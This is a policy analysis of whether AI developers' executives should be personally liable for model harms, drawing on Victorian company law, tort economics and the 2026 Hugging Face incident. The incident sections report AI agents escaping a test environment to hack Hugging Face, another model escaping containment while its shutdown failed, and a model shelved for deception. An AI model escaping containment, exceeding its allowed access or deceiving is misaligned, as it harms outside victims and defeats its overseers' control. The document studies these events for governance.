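In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden, with faster approvals, fewer posts that need approval in advance and less annual checking of junior staff. They planned to make the first rule changes in 2026 and leave the larger ones for legislation. They kept the central idea that a named person answers for each part of the business. The reforms therefore reflect a judgement that the paperwork had become excessive, but they do not show whether the regime makes banks safer.

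### Refusals, caution and silence

Northcote's fear has some modern support. India's Companies Act of 2013 made independent directors, who sit on the board but do not help run the company, personally liable for wrongdoing that they knew about or had failed to act diligently to prevent. Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, found that this liability deterred people from serving, especially at companies facing a high risk of lawsuits or regulatory action, which most need a good independent director. The finding is about part-time directors with modest fees, who give up little by resigning. A chief executive with millions in pay and shares has much stronger reasons to stay.

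Managers who stay may become too cautious. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 American states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2021) found that the affected companies then spent more on research and obtained more patents, including patents in fields new to them. A weaker threat of lawsuits could plausibly encourage both worthwhile experiments and waste, which would reconcile this finding with the apparently contradictory Nevada result. Neither study measured the harm that new products did to strangers.

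For safety, the greatest danger of personal liability is that people stop reporting problems or writing them down. Until 2001, for example, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes. Parliament then made reporting compulsory but confidential, and protected those who reported from penalties. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after it, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked for Naviair, the country's air traffic service. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

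Some of the increase must come from the new duty to report and from controllers reporting trivial matters. Even so, most of the near misses had apparently gone unreported when reporting them was risky. Controllers are not executives, and a law could protect staff who report a danger while punishing the manager who ignores it. But a manager who expects to answer personally for every warning she receives has a motive to receive fewer. The British regime tries to counter this by making liability depend on whether she took reasonable steps, so she can be at fault for not asking about problems.

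### What has been tested on physical safety

There is fairly strong evidence that people borrow and lend more cautiously when their own wealth is exposed. The New England study supports this for managers, and the American double-liability studies support it for owners. It is much less certain that the threat of a lawsuit or a fine has the same effect on modern executives, who are usually protected by their company or an insurer.

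The law has long allowed prosecutions of individual managers over workplace safety, but the best research on preventing workplace injuries tests pressure on companies. California inspects some workplaces at random, which allows a comparison like that in a medical trial. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspectors could fine the companies, but managers did not have to pay the fines themselves.

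Individual prosecutions are too rare for a comparison like this. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia in 2010, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the company that owned the mine, of conspiring to break safety rules. In 2016 a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. American coal mining deaths fell from 48 in 2010 to 12 in 2015 and eight in 2016. Most of the fall came before the verdict, while inspectors were stricter and the industry was shrinking, so it is weak evidence that the prosecution made managers more careful.

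Malpractice suits provide more evidence, because patients can sue doctors personally for careless treatment and many American states have limited the damages. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable harm to hospital patients gradually rose in five states after they introduced limits between 2003 and 2005. But most of the 37 studies reviewed in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020) found no link between the threat of liability and the quality of care.

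Liability also made doctors spend money on precautions that did little good. Kessler and McClellan studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996). In states that reduced doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial increase in deaths or complications.

Doctors carry insurance that pays almost all such claims, so these studies, too, measure the effect of a weakened threat. Doctors also treat one patient at a time and can see the result, which is very different from a chief executive deciding how much testing a product needs. Nobody seems to have compared the number of people hurt by companies whose executives were personally liable for injuries with the number hurt by similar companies whose executives were not.

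## How do harms from AI models differ from the debts of a Victorian company?

The Victorian reformers wanted managers to be liable for a company's debts to lenders and suppliers, who had chosen to give it credit. An executive held liable for a safety decision would owe money to people a model had harmed, and nobody can know beforehand who they will be or how much they will lose. Some of these differences strengthen the case for personal liability, and others weaken it.

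### Coal on credit

Suppose that in 1870 a merchant delivers £500 of coal to a factory on credit. The invoice states how much the company owes and to whom. If the company fails and its directors have unlimited liability, their liability doesn't depend on whether ordering the coal was careless.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital loses income, patients wait for operations, and one of them dies. A court has to put a price on each loss. It also has to decide whether the criminals could have carried out the attack without the model, whether more testing would have stopped them, and who at the developer should have known of the danger.

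| | A company's debt | Model-level harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The contract fixes it | Unknown until the harm happens, and often disputed |
| Who is owed | Someone who chose to deal with the company | Often a stranger |
| When a director or executive pays | When the company is insolvent | If she was at fault, even when the company is solvent |
| What the claimant must prove | That the debt exists | The loss, its cause and usually somebody's fault |
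| Limit on the size | What lenders think the company can repay | None |

A Victorian company's debts usually bore some relation to its means, because nobody would have lent £15 million to a factory worth £20,000. But an accident involving an AI model can do any amount of damage, however little the company or its managers own.

The 1867 option also applied only when a company could not pay its debts. If a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars causes $10 million of harm, it can compensate the victims in full, and directors with unlimited liability would owe nothing. The case for making an executive pay personally must then rest on punishing her or making other executives more careful.

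### Victims who never agreed to the risk

The Victorian lawyer Edward Cox complained that limited liability capped what people paid for their wrongs as well as their debts. In 1991 the American law professors Hansmann and Kraakman developed this objection into an economic argument in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. Victims, unlike lenders, cannot bargain over the risk of not being paid, so the owners alone decide how much of their property to expose to a victim's claim.

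Suppose a chemical plant could do $100 million of damage, and its owners put it in a company worth $5 million. They would bear the full cost of any safety equipment but at most $5 million of the damage from an accident, so they would spend too little on safety. They might also build a plant that would not be worth building if they had to pay for all the harm it caused.

Hansmann and Kraakman cite some evidence that businesses respond to this incentive. In hazardous American industries, the rate of small-firm formation rose noticeably between 1967 and 1980, and the economists who measured the rise attributed it largely to a wish to avoid injury claims. Large companies put their dangerous work into subsidiaries for the same reason.

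They propose making shareholders pay whatever the company cannot, in proportion to their shares. Suppose a model does $10 billion more damage than its developer can pay for. A founder and a pension fund that each own 5% would owe $500 million apiece, and a hired chief executive with 0.1% would owe $10 million. In a commandite, the pension fund would owe nothing and the managers would owe the whole $10 billion.

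Hansmann and Kraakman also suggest why nineteenth-century law offers so little guidance on injuries. Accidents big enough to bankrupt a large company were presumably rare, so lawmakers adopted a rule that suited lenders and applied it to victims without much thought. This is a guess, but it fits the debates of the 1850s, in which Mill and Collier discussed creditors at length and hardly mentioned strangers. If it is right, Parliament never carefully considered whether managers should pay for injuries.

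Part of the argument also applies to managers, because victims of a model can no more bargain with the developer's chief executive than with its shareholders. But Hansmann and Kraakman considered and rejected making directors and officers pay what the company could not. They thought it would work for a small firm that could buy enough insurance, because its managers would insist on buying it. But if insurance were unavailable, or the possible damage far exceeded what the managers owned, they expected managers to spend too much on safety or, more probably, to resign. Those who stayed might be willing to run an extremely dangerous business for a very high salary, knowing they could never pay for most of the damage.

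Shareholders can also protect themselves by spreading their money across a hundred companies, so that a disaster at one of them is bearable. Managers cannot spread their risk in the same way, because a chief executive usually works for one company and often keeps much of her wealth in it.

Glynn, in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, complains that most writers who considered extending liability to managers had dismissed it with little analysis. He wants lawmakers to seriously consider holding top officers liable for their companies' torts. Hansmann and Kraakman's objections are strongest against the rule most like the Victorian one, under which managers would cover the company's shortfall whether or not they were at fault. They accept that some liability for managers, including criminal liability, may be necessary to deter serious offences that are hard to detect. An executive's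 concealment of bad test results would be a good example.

### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how people behave when they can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, because that is all a court can take.

In his model, a person takes care at a cost of *x*, which reduces the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *L*. The best level of care for society as a whole minimizes *x + p(x)L*. But suppose the person owns only *y*, which is less than *L*, and must pay for any accident however careful he was. If he cares only about his average loss, he will minimize *x + p(x)y*, which usually means taking less care.

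Suppose a precaution takes $2,500 worth of effort and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 4%. It reduces the expected harm to others by $6,000, so it is well worth taking. But under strict liability, a person with $30,000 can lose only that much, so the precaution reduces his expected loss by just $1,800, from $3,000 to $1,200. He does not take it because the effort outweighs what he saves.

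Under a negligence rule he would take the precaution, because a careful person owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the precaution would save him the whole $3,000. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives people with limited means a stronger reason to be careful. The rule still fails if they own too little. With $20,000, the person in the example would save only $2,000 and would skip the precaution under either rule.

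This is a reason to prefer fault-based liability for AI executives to the Victorian kind. However, Shavell assumes that everyone knows how much care the law requires. A chief executive deciding how long to test a new model has much less guidance.

The amounts at stake with AI make the problem far worse. Suppose a release has one chance in 1,000 of causing $50 billion of harm, and another month of testing would remove the danger. The month is worth $50 million to the people at risk. The chief executive will lose a $500,000 bonus if she waits. If she owns $20 million, her average loss from releasing now is only $20,000, and money alone gives her no reason to wait. If she owns $1 billion, it is $1 million, and she does better to wait. (Most people fear ruin more than these averages allow, so the real effect may be larger.)

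A developer worth $300 billion could pay for a $50 billion disaster in full, so the company has a $50 million incentive to wait. Its chief executive may feel only a small part of that incentive, depending on how many shares she owns and how the board would treat her. Personal liability could narrow the gap between her interests and the company's. Her fortune would add little to the victims' compensation after a disaster of that size. At a start-up with $5 million whose founder had $50 million, the founder's fortune could matter a great deal to the victims.

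Shavell discusses several remedies. The law could require people to buy insurance, which helps if insurers can see how careful their customers are and makes matters worse if they cannot. It could also regulate safety directly or threaten prison. Prison may deter someone even when the possible damages exceed everything he owns, but it is costly to society and compensates nobody. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) favours preventive safety rules for harms that would exceed a company's means. It adds that judges sometimes limit damages they consider too large, so even a developer able to pay might not have to.

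### From the executive's decision to the victim

Several parties can contribute to a harm caused by an AI model. One company may train the model, another adapt it, a third run it on its computers and a customer give it instructions. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place might blame the customer, the maker of the agent or the developer of the model inside it.

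Victims may have trouble discovering that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. Even if the victim finds out, the developer can argue that the thief's crime was the real cause. American courts tend to accept this argument only if the developer could not have foreseen the misuse, which is hard to claim when developers themselves have warned about it. Nuclear power offers a stricter precedent. A plant's operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if it failed to secure the plant properly (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

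Courts can sometimes infer that a company was careless without knowing exactly what went wrong. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, that alone may be enough to establish fault. This helps a victim sue the company, but it does much less to show which engineer or executive was careless. Each additional person involved therefore weakens the case for personal liability more than the case for liability in general.

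The harm can also come years after the decision that caused it. Suppose a chief executive approves a model in 2027 and leaves in 2028, and the model causes a disaster that bankrupts the developer in 2030. Under the 1867 rules, the directors of 2030 would pay, though they may never have seen the tests, and she would owe nothing because she had left more than a year earlier. LoPucki proposes in *Against Limited Liability* that whoever controlled a company at the time of the wrongful act should be liable instead, even if that person owned no shares. This would make a founder who ran the developer as he liked liable, but perhaps not a hired chief executive who answered to a strong board.

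The delay before harm appears is one of the better arguments for holding executives personally liable, since both the executive and the company may be gone by then. Hansmann and Kraakman note that American states commonly let victims sue the shareholders of a dissolved company for three to five years, but some hazards take longer to emerge, and a lawsuit can then take years more.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can copy and run it. A company that has borrowed too much can stop borrowing, but a developer cannot recall weights that strangers have already downloaded, or make them install a correction. The decision to publish is therefore unusually important, and it is often easier to trace to particular people than a long series of small choices about training. However, a later user may have removed the model's safeguards.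 Courts are also reluctant to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, so a victim would probably have to prove that publishing the weights was careless.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the difficulties about causation don't arise here because no customer or outside business stood between the developer and the victim, but it is still hard to say who should have been personally liable.

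The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A law that made executives liable only for releasing or selling a dangerous model would not have covered it. Kierans and colleagues had warned a year earlier that an advanced system could cause harm during development. A developer has more control over a model while using it internally than after releasing it, which strengthens the case for holding its managers responsible.

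OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's postmortem of 26 August, shows that many people had a part in the incident. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. That is a reasonable way to measure a danger, but it makes supervision more important, and OpenAI ran the tests without the automatic monitors it already used on many of its training runs. The postmortem does not name who chose to run the tests without them.

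In late May an internal team noticed an agent breaking its restrictions on internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after agents had disabled part of the research system, OpenAI opened a security incident and repaired the weaknesses it found. The leaders handling the response did not realise how significant the agents' earlier behaviour was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

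The people who saw the warnings were apparently not the ones who decided how OpenAI would run its tests. An on-call engineer who gives bad advice may be careless, but suing the engineer would do little to change how a large company supervises its models. The leaders had more power and, by OpenAI's account, knew less. Under the California test in *Frances T.*, a leader could be liable for a hazard that was within their control and that they had reason to know about. A claimant would have to show that the team's observations in May, or the alert in June, gave that particular leader reason to know of the hazard.

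The company is easier to hold liable because a court can consider what all its staff knew and did. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, an available precaution would probably have prevented the harm. The estimate may be too generous, though, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

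The general danger was foreseeable, although the agents exploited some software flaws that nobody had known about. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar accident, in which a model under test creates a computer worm that escapes through a weakness in the company's defences. Knowing that tests may go wrong, even without knowing how, is a strong reason for a developer to monitor them, and so a strong reason to blame the company if it doesn't. It is a weaker basis for blaming an executive who had reasonably left the tests to specialists and received no warning about them.

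### Who sued, and whom

Hugging Face lost control of some internal data and several credentials but found no sign of tampering with its public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out the intrusion, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

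Delangue asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*), but he did not sue. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on good relations with the rest of the industry, and notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the company recovered its losses privately. A Victorian supplier with an unpaid bill had much less reason not to sue. If victims of AI harms often prefer a partnership to a lawsuit, executives have little to fear from private claims, whatever their legal liability.

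On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the non-profit's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The suit names the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, but no executive (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). The non-profit relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

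California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents in tests more than 80 times (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If a court accepts that figure, OpenAI will find it harder to say the attack surprised it. The company replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

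Bonta wants a fine of $2,500 for each violation, the surrender of profits and an order that OpenAI change its practices. A state can seek such an order even when the injured company does not want to go to court, and the Victorian option had no equivalent to this.

Since the incident, OpenAI has begun to write clearer rules about who can stop a test and who must approve restarting it. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If these rules had existed in June, there would have been a record of who let the test continue and what that person knew. The rules would also make it much harder for an executive who approved a restart after a serious warning to say that the decision was someone else's.

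## Would personal liability change the safety decisions of AI developers?

A chief executive deciding whether to release a model early will weigh what she could gain against what she could lose. Personal liability increases what she could lose, but usually by far less than the possible damages suggest. Rough arithmetic shows why, and it also suggests that the threat would deter common, moderate harms better than the catastrophes that worry most proponents of liability.

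### What an executive can expect to lose

Her expected loss is four numbers multiplied together:

expected personal loss = *p* × *q* × *s* × the smaller of *H* and *W*

*p* is the chance that her decision causes harm, *q* is the chance that a court then holds her liable, and *s* is the share she must pay after insurance and indemnification. *H* is the harm and *W* is her wealth. The formula uses the smaller of *H* and *W* because she cannot pay more than she owns, which is the judgment-proof problem again. The figures in the table are illustrative.

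| | Rare catastrophe | Common smaller harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (*p*) | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Chance that a court holds her liable (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Share she pays herself (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm (*H*) | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Her wealth (*W*) | $500 million | $500 million |
| Her expected loss | $50,000 | $750,000 |
| The public's expected loss | $100 million | $3 million |

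(Insurance that paid half of a $100 billion bill would not save any of her fortune, so for the catastrophe *s* is better read as the chance that nobody else settles the claims against her.)

Suppose releasing the catastrophic model a month early, before the last tests, is worth $50 million to her. The public's expected loss would be $100 million, so she ought to wait. But her own expected loss is only $50,000, a thousandth of her gain.

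Tougher courts would make little difference. If they always held her liable and nobody paid any of the damages for her, her expected loss would rise to $500,000, which is still 1% of what she gains. With a fortune of $500 million, she would have a financial reason to wait only if the chance of catastrophe were above 10%.

The $750,000 expected loss from the smaller harm would not outweigh a $50 million gain either. But most safety decisions involve precautions that cost the executive much less. Suppose two more weeks of work on a chatbot would cut the chance of harm from 0.3 to 0.1. Her expected loss would fall by $500,000, so if the delay costs her $200,000 of her bonus, she does better to wait. She is also more likely to take the threat of liability seriously, because with harms this common she would soon see other executives pay.

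Because she would fear ruin, she would give the threat more weight than its average cost. Economists often assume that losing half of a fortune hurts equally whether the fortune is large or small. On that assumption, an executive with $500 million would pay about $230,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of losing 99% of her wealth. That is more than four times the $50,000 in the table, but less than half a percent of her gain. She may care more about her reputation than her money, but a catastrophe would damage it whether or not the law made her liable.

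Prison differs from damages because insurance cannot cover it. Suppose she would give up her whole $500 million to stay out of prison, and a catastrophe would lead to her conviction one time in five. If the law punishes her only after a catastrophe, the threat is equivalent to losing just $100,000, because a catastrophe is so unlikely. If the law instead punishes her for hiding a failed test, whether or not anyone is hurt, the threat no longer depends on the chance of a catastrophe. A one-in-ten chance of conviction would then offset the $50 million she hopes to gain. A regulator could likewise ban her from running companies for breaking a testing rule, without waiting for a catastrophe. For a founder in her thirties, a ban could cost more than any likely award of damages.

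The formula also assumes that an executive is careless because she has too little to lose. Friedman notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Someone who keeps building AI at those odds is already accepting a risk to himself much worse than a lawsuit. Friedman argues that developers continue because each expects its rivals to go ahead anyway. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been "dragging" his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he decided they were coming whatever he did. Making one executive liable would not change that expectation, but making all of them liable might, since each could then expect the others to slow down too. That liability would not bind developers in countries without such a law.

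### What the executives own

AI executives differ widely in what they gain from an early release. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. OpenAI paid him $76,001 in 2023, according to its tax return. He has other reasons to want OpenAI to succeed, including investments in companies that do business with it. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta in 2025 but controlled about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes. Forbes estimated that year that each of Anthropic's seven founders held about 2% of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

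If each of these companies had to pay $10 billion in damages and its value fell by the same amount, Zuckerberg would lose about $1.3 billion, one of Anthropic's founders would lose $200 million, and Altman, if he still had no shares, would lose nothing. A large judgment against a company would therefore already cost some executives more than a court would probably order them to pay personally. A new law imposing personal liability would add most to the risks of an executive like Altman, who has great influence over safety decisions but owned no part of the company.

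Dismissal is not much of a threat to Mark Zuckerberg or Sam Altman. Zuckerberg's shareholder votes at Meta protect him, and OpenAI's board had to take Altman back five days after dismissing him.

### What OpenAI did without a new law

OpenAI slowed its own work three times in August and September 2026, although no new law had made its executives personally liable. These decisions are the best available evidence of what already makes a frontier developer careful.

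On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its newest models, and put off its largest planned training run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook from April 2025, required safeguards for a model at that level even during development. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

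On 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). It also abandoned training the escaped model and planned to start again.

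On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and telling users what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the company had found high levels of deception. OpenAI still had a new model to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month.

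Each of the three decisions followed a specific failure or warning sign, so that evidence probably influenced them considerably. But OpenAI was also under other pressures. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online. The company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training may have hurt the company less than usual if it freed some of that power for customers.

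OpenAI also faced legal pressure. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about it. In May, OpenAI (2026) had explained how it was aligning its practices with company-level rules in California and the European Union. Altman was already a defendant in the Raine family's case and in Florida's. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these mattered, so the pauses show only that a developer may slow down without a new law on personal liability, not that it would do so if its leaders had no legal worries.

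In June and early July, OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests continue. The company paused its training after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Personal liability would add something only if it made someone stop at the earlier point, when the evidence is unclear and nobody outside the company knows about it.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some researchers and other staff fear their executives will choose profits over safety. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. That is a real sacrifice, but a company can later decide not to make it. OpenAI was tightening its own safety rules during the August pause, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models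 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it could also loosen them.

Executives who want to slow down also face a legal risk. Amodei called for the industry to slow development so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman supported him. TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. It would be unreasonable to punish executives for racing while suing them for agreeing not to. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption for safety agreements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls more broadly for joint action by developers together with government measures "that shift incentives". At the end of September, leaders of several of the largest developers signed an accord at the White House promising internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight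 of safety. Tsetis welcomed it but objected that it was voluntary.

### Side effects, and what a law could do about them

Danish air traffic controllers reported many more near misses once the law protected them from punishment. Fear of personal liability could reduce reporting at an AI developer. OpenAI publishes reports of its models' misbehaviour, and any employee may propose an incident for publication, according to 日本時事新聞. California is already using OpenAI's admissions against the company in its lawsuit. If Altman had to pay damages himself, he would have a reason to want fewer reports, and his staff would know that.

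A law could require developers to keep test results and report serious incidents, and make it riskier for an executive to hide a problem than to admit one. It could also stop claimants from using a prompt, honest report as proof of fault. AI developers have an advantage over most industries because their monitoring software records events automatically. For example, OpenAI could say to the minute when staff acknowledged the alarm on 20 September. But these logs would not record an engineer telling her manager that the tests look bad, or the manager asking her not to put it in an email.

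Executives might also try to avoid liability by leaving decisions to their subordinates, if liability falls on whoever made the decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes this harder because the company's leadership must approve or reject the safeguards that a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends. A committee of the board oversees the result. But in June on-call staff advised that a hacking test could continue, and a decision like that may never reach the leadership. A rule like the senior managers regime for British banks would make a named executive answer for whether on-call staff had clear instructions and the authority to stop a test.

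Developers could threaten to move abroad. A company can change its state of registration by filing some papers, and some have moved their registration to Nevada for its lenient rules on directors. But those rules concern what directors owe the company. Courts usually apply the tort law of the place where the victim was hurt, so a developer that moved to Singapore could still face claims from patients in Ohio. Its executives would be harder to arrest or collect money from if they moved too, but they would have to leave behind many of their staff and customers. The threat is more serious from a small new developer than from one with thousands of employees in California. International rules would weaken the threat, and OpenAI says it will argue for compatible approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

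Sir Stafford Northcote worried in 1879 that liability would drive away good directors. In AI, it might drive away the people who take the risks most seriously. Suppose two candidates for chief executive each own $500 million, and each thinks a catastrophe would have a one in ten chance of ruining them financially. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, so her expected loss from taking the job is $500,000. The other puts it at 0.01%, for an expected loss of $5,000. The developer would have to pay the more worried candidate more to take the same job.

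Personal liability is most likely to deter worried candidates from executive jobs when it does not depend on fault. If careful executives owe nothing, a worried candidate can reduce her risk by being careful, as she would have been anyway. She may even prefer such a law, because it gives her a reason to refuse investors who want a faster release. But she has to trust the courts to recognise careful work, and after a catastrophe a jury may find it hard to believe that anyone had been careful.

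The last side effect is particular to AI. A developer whose executives were liable for what they released could keep its best models to itself. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to do this for safety reasons. Unreleased models are valuable enough to make it attractive. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An internal model can still do harm outside the company, as the one that broke into Hugging Face did. OpenAI's staff also use some unreleased models for ordinary work, where the models have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.

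The remedy is to make executives answer for how they train and use models as well as how they release them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would go further and regulate the whole company instead of individual models. His main reason is that developers update their models so often that it is getting hard to say what counts as one model. Rules for the company would also cover its internal research.

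### Six designs compared

The designs in the table would expose an executive to quite different risks, and only some of them depend on a disaster happening first.

| Design | What triggers it | What the executive can lose | What it would mainly change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability for company debts | The company cannot pay | Everything she owns | Borrowing, and caution at small developers | No effect while the company can pay |
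| Capped multiple of pay or shares | The company fails or causes serious harm | A known sum | The same, with less reason to refuse the job | Some executives have little pay or few shares |
| Named officer certifies safety | A false or careless certificate | A fine, a ban or prison | Testing and records before a release | Signing may become a formality |
| Criminal liability for concealment or recklessness | Hiding results, or knowingly taking a serious risk | Her freedom | Honesty about bad results | Hard to prove |
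| Deferred pay that she can forfeit | A breach or harm that comes to light within some years | The pay held back | Attention to harm that appears later | Somebody must be willing to take the money |
| Company liability with compulsory insurance | Harm the company causes | Her part of the company's loss | The price of a risky release | Insurers may be unable to cover it |

Victorian-style unlimited liability for company debts would have little effect on safety decisions at the largest AI developers, which could pay for most harms without their directors' money. It would give directors a reason to borrow less, which could leave more money to compensate victims. At a small start-up, a moderate accident could cost the founder everything she owns, so she would have good reason to be careful.

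A capped multiple, like the one Goodhart and Postel-Vinay suggest for bankers, is easier for a cautious person to accept. But pay is a poor measure of what AI leaders have at stake. A cap of three times pay would be about $228,000 for Altman, based on his 2023 pay, and $3 for Zuckerberg, based on his $1 salary. A multiple of the value of their shares would also work poorly, since Altman would have owed nothing in 2025 and Zuckerberg could have owed more than $100 billion. The law would have to set a fixed sum for each post or count every way an executive profits.

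Certification makes an executive responsible before anything goes wrong. Since 2002 American law has required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. The rule has not always been easy to enforce. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the healthcare company HealthSouth and the first chief executive tried under the rule, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

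Accountants also know what correct accounts look like much better than anyone knows what a safe model looks like. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but admits that these cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. An officer who had to certify that a model was safe would either refuse or sign a statement she could not know to be true. She could honestly certify narrower facts, such as which tests the company ran, what the results were, whether the monitors were working and which warnings were unresolved.

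OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and these reviews are obvious times for an executive to sign a certificate. The certificates would have shown who moved a model to the next stage and what she knew. The law would also need to require a certificate when dangerous tests start, since the July attack began in the research stage.

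Ball would reward certification instead of punishing people for getting it wrong. Developers could choose to have private bodies, licensed by the government, check that they met a high standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort claims when customers misused their models. This is optional, as the 1867 scheme was, but companies would have a much better reason to use it because they could not get this protection otherwise. People harmed by customers would lose a claim against the developer. The private bodies might also compete for business by being lenient, a danger that Ball recognises and tries to guard against.

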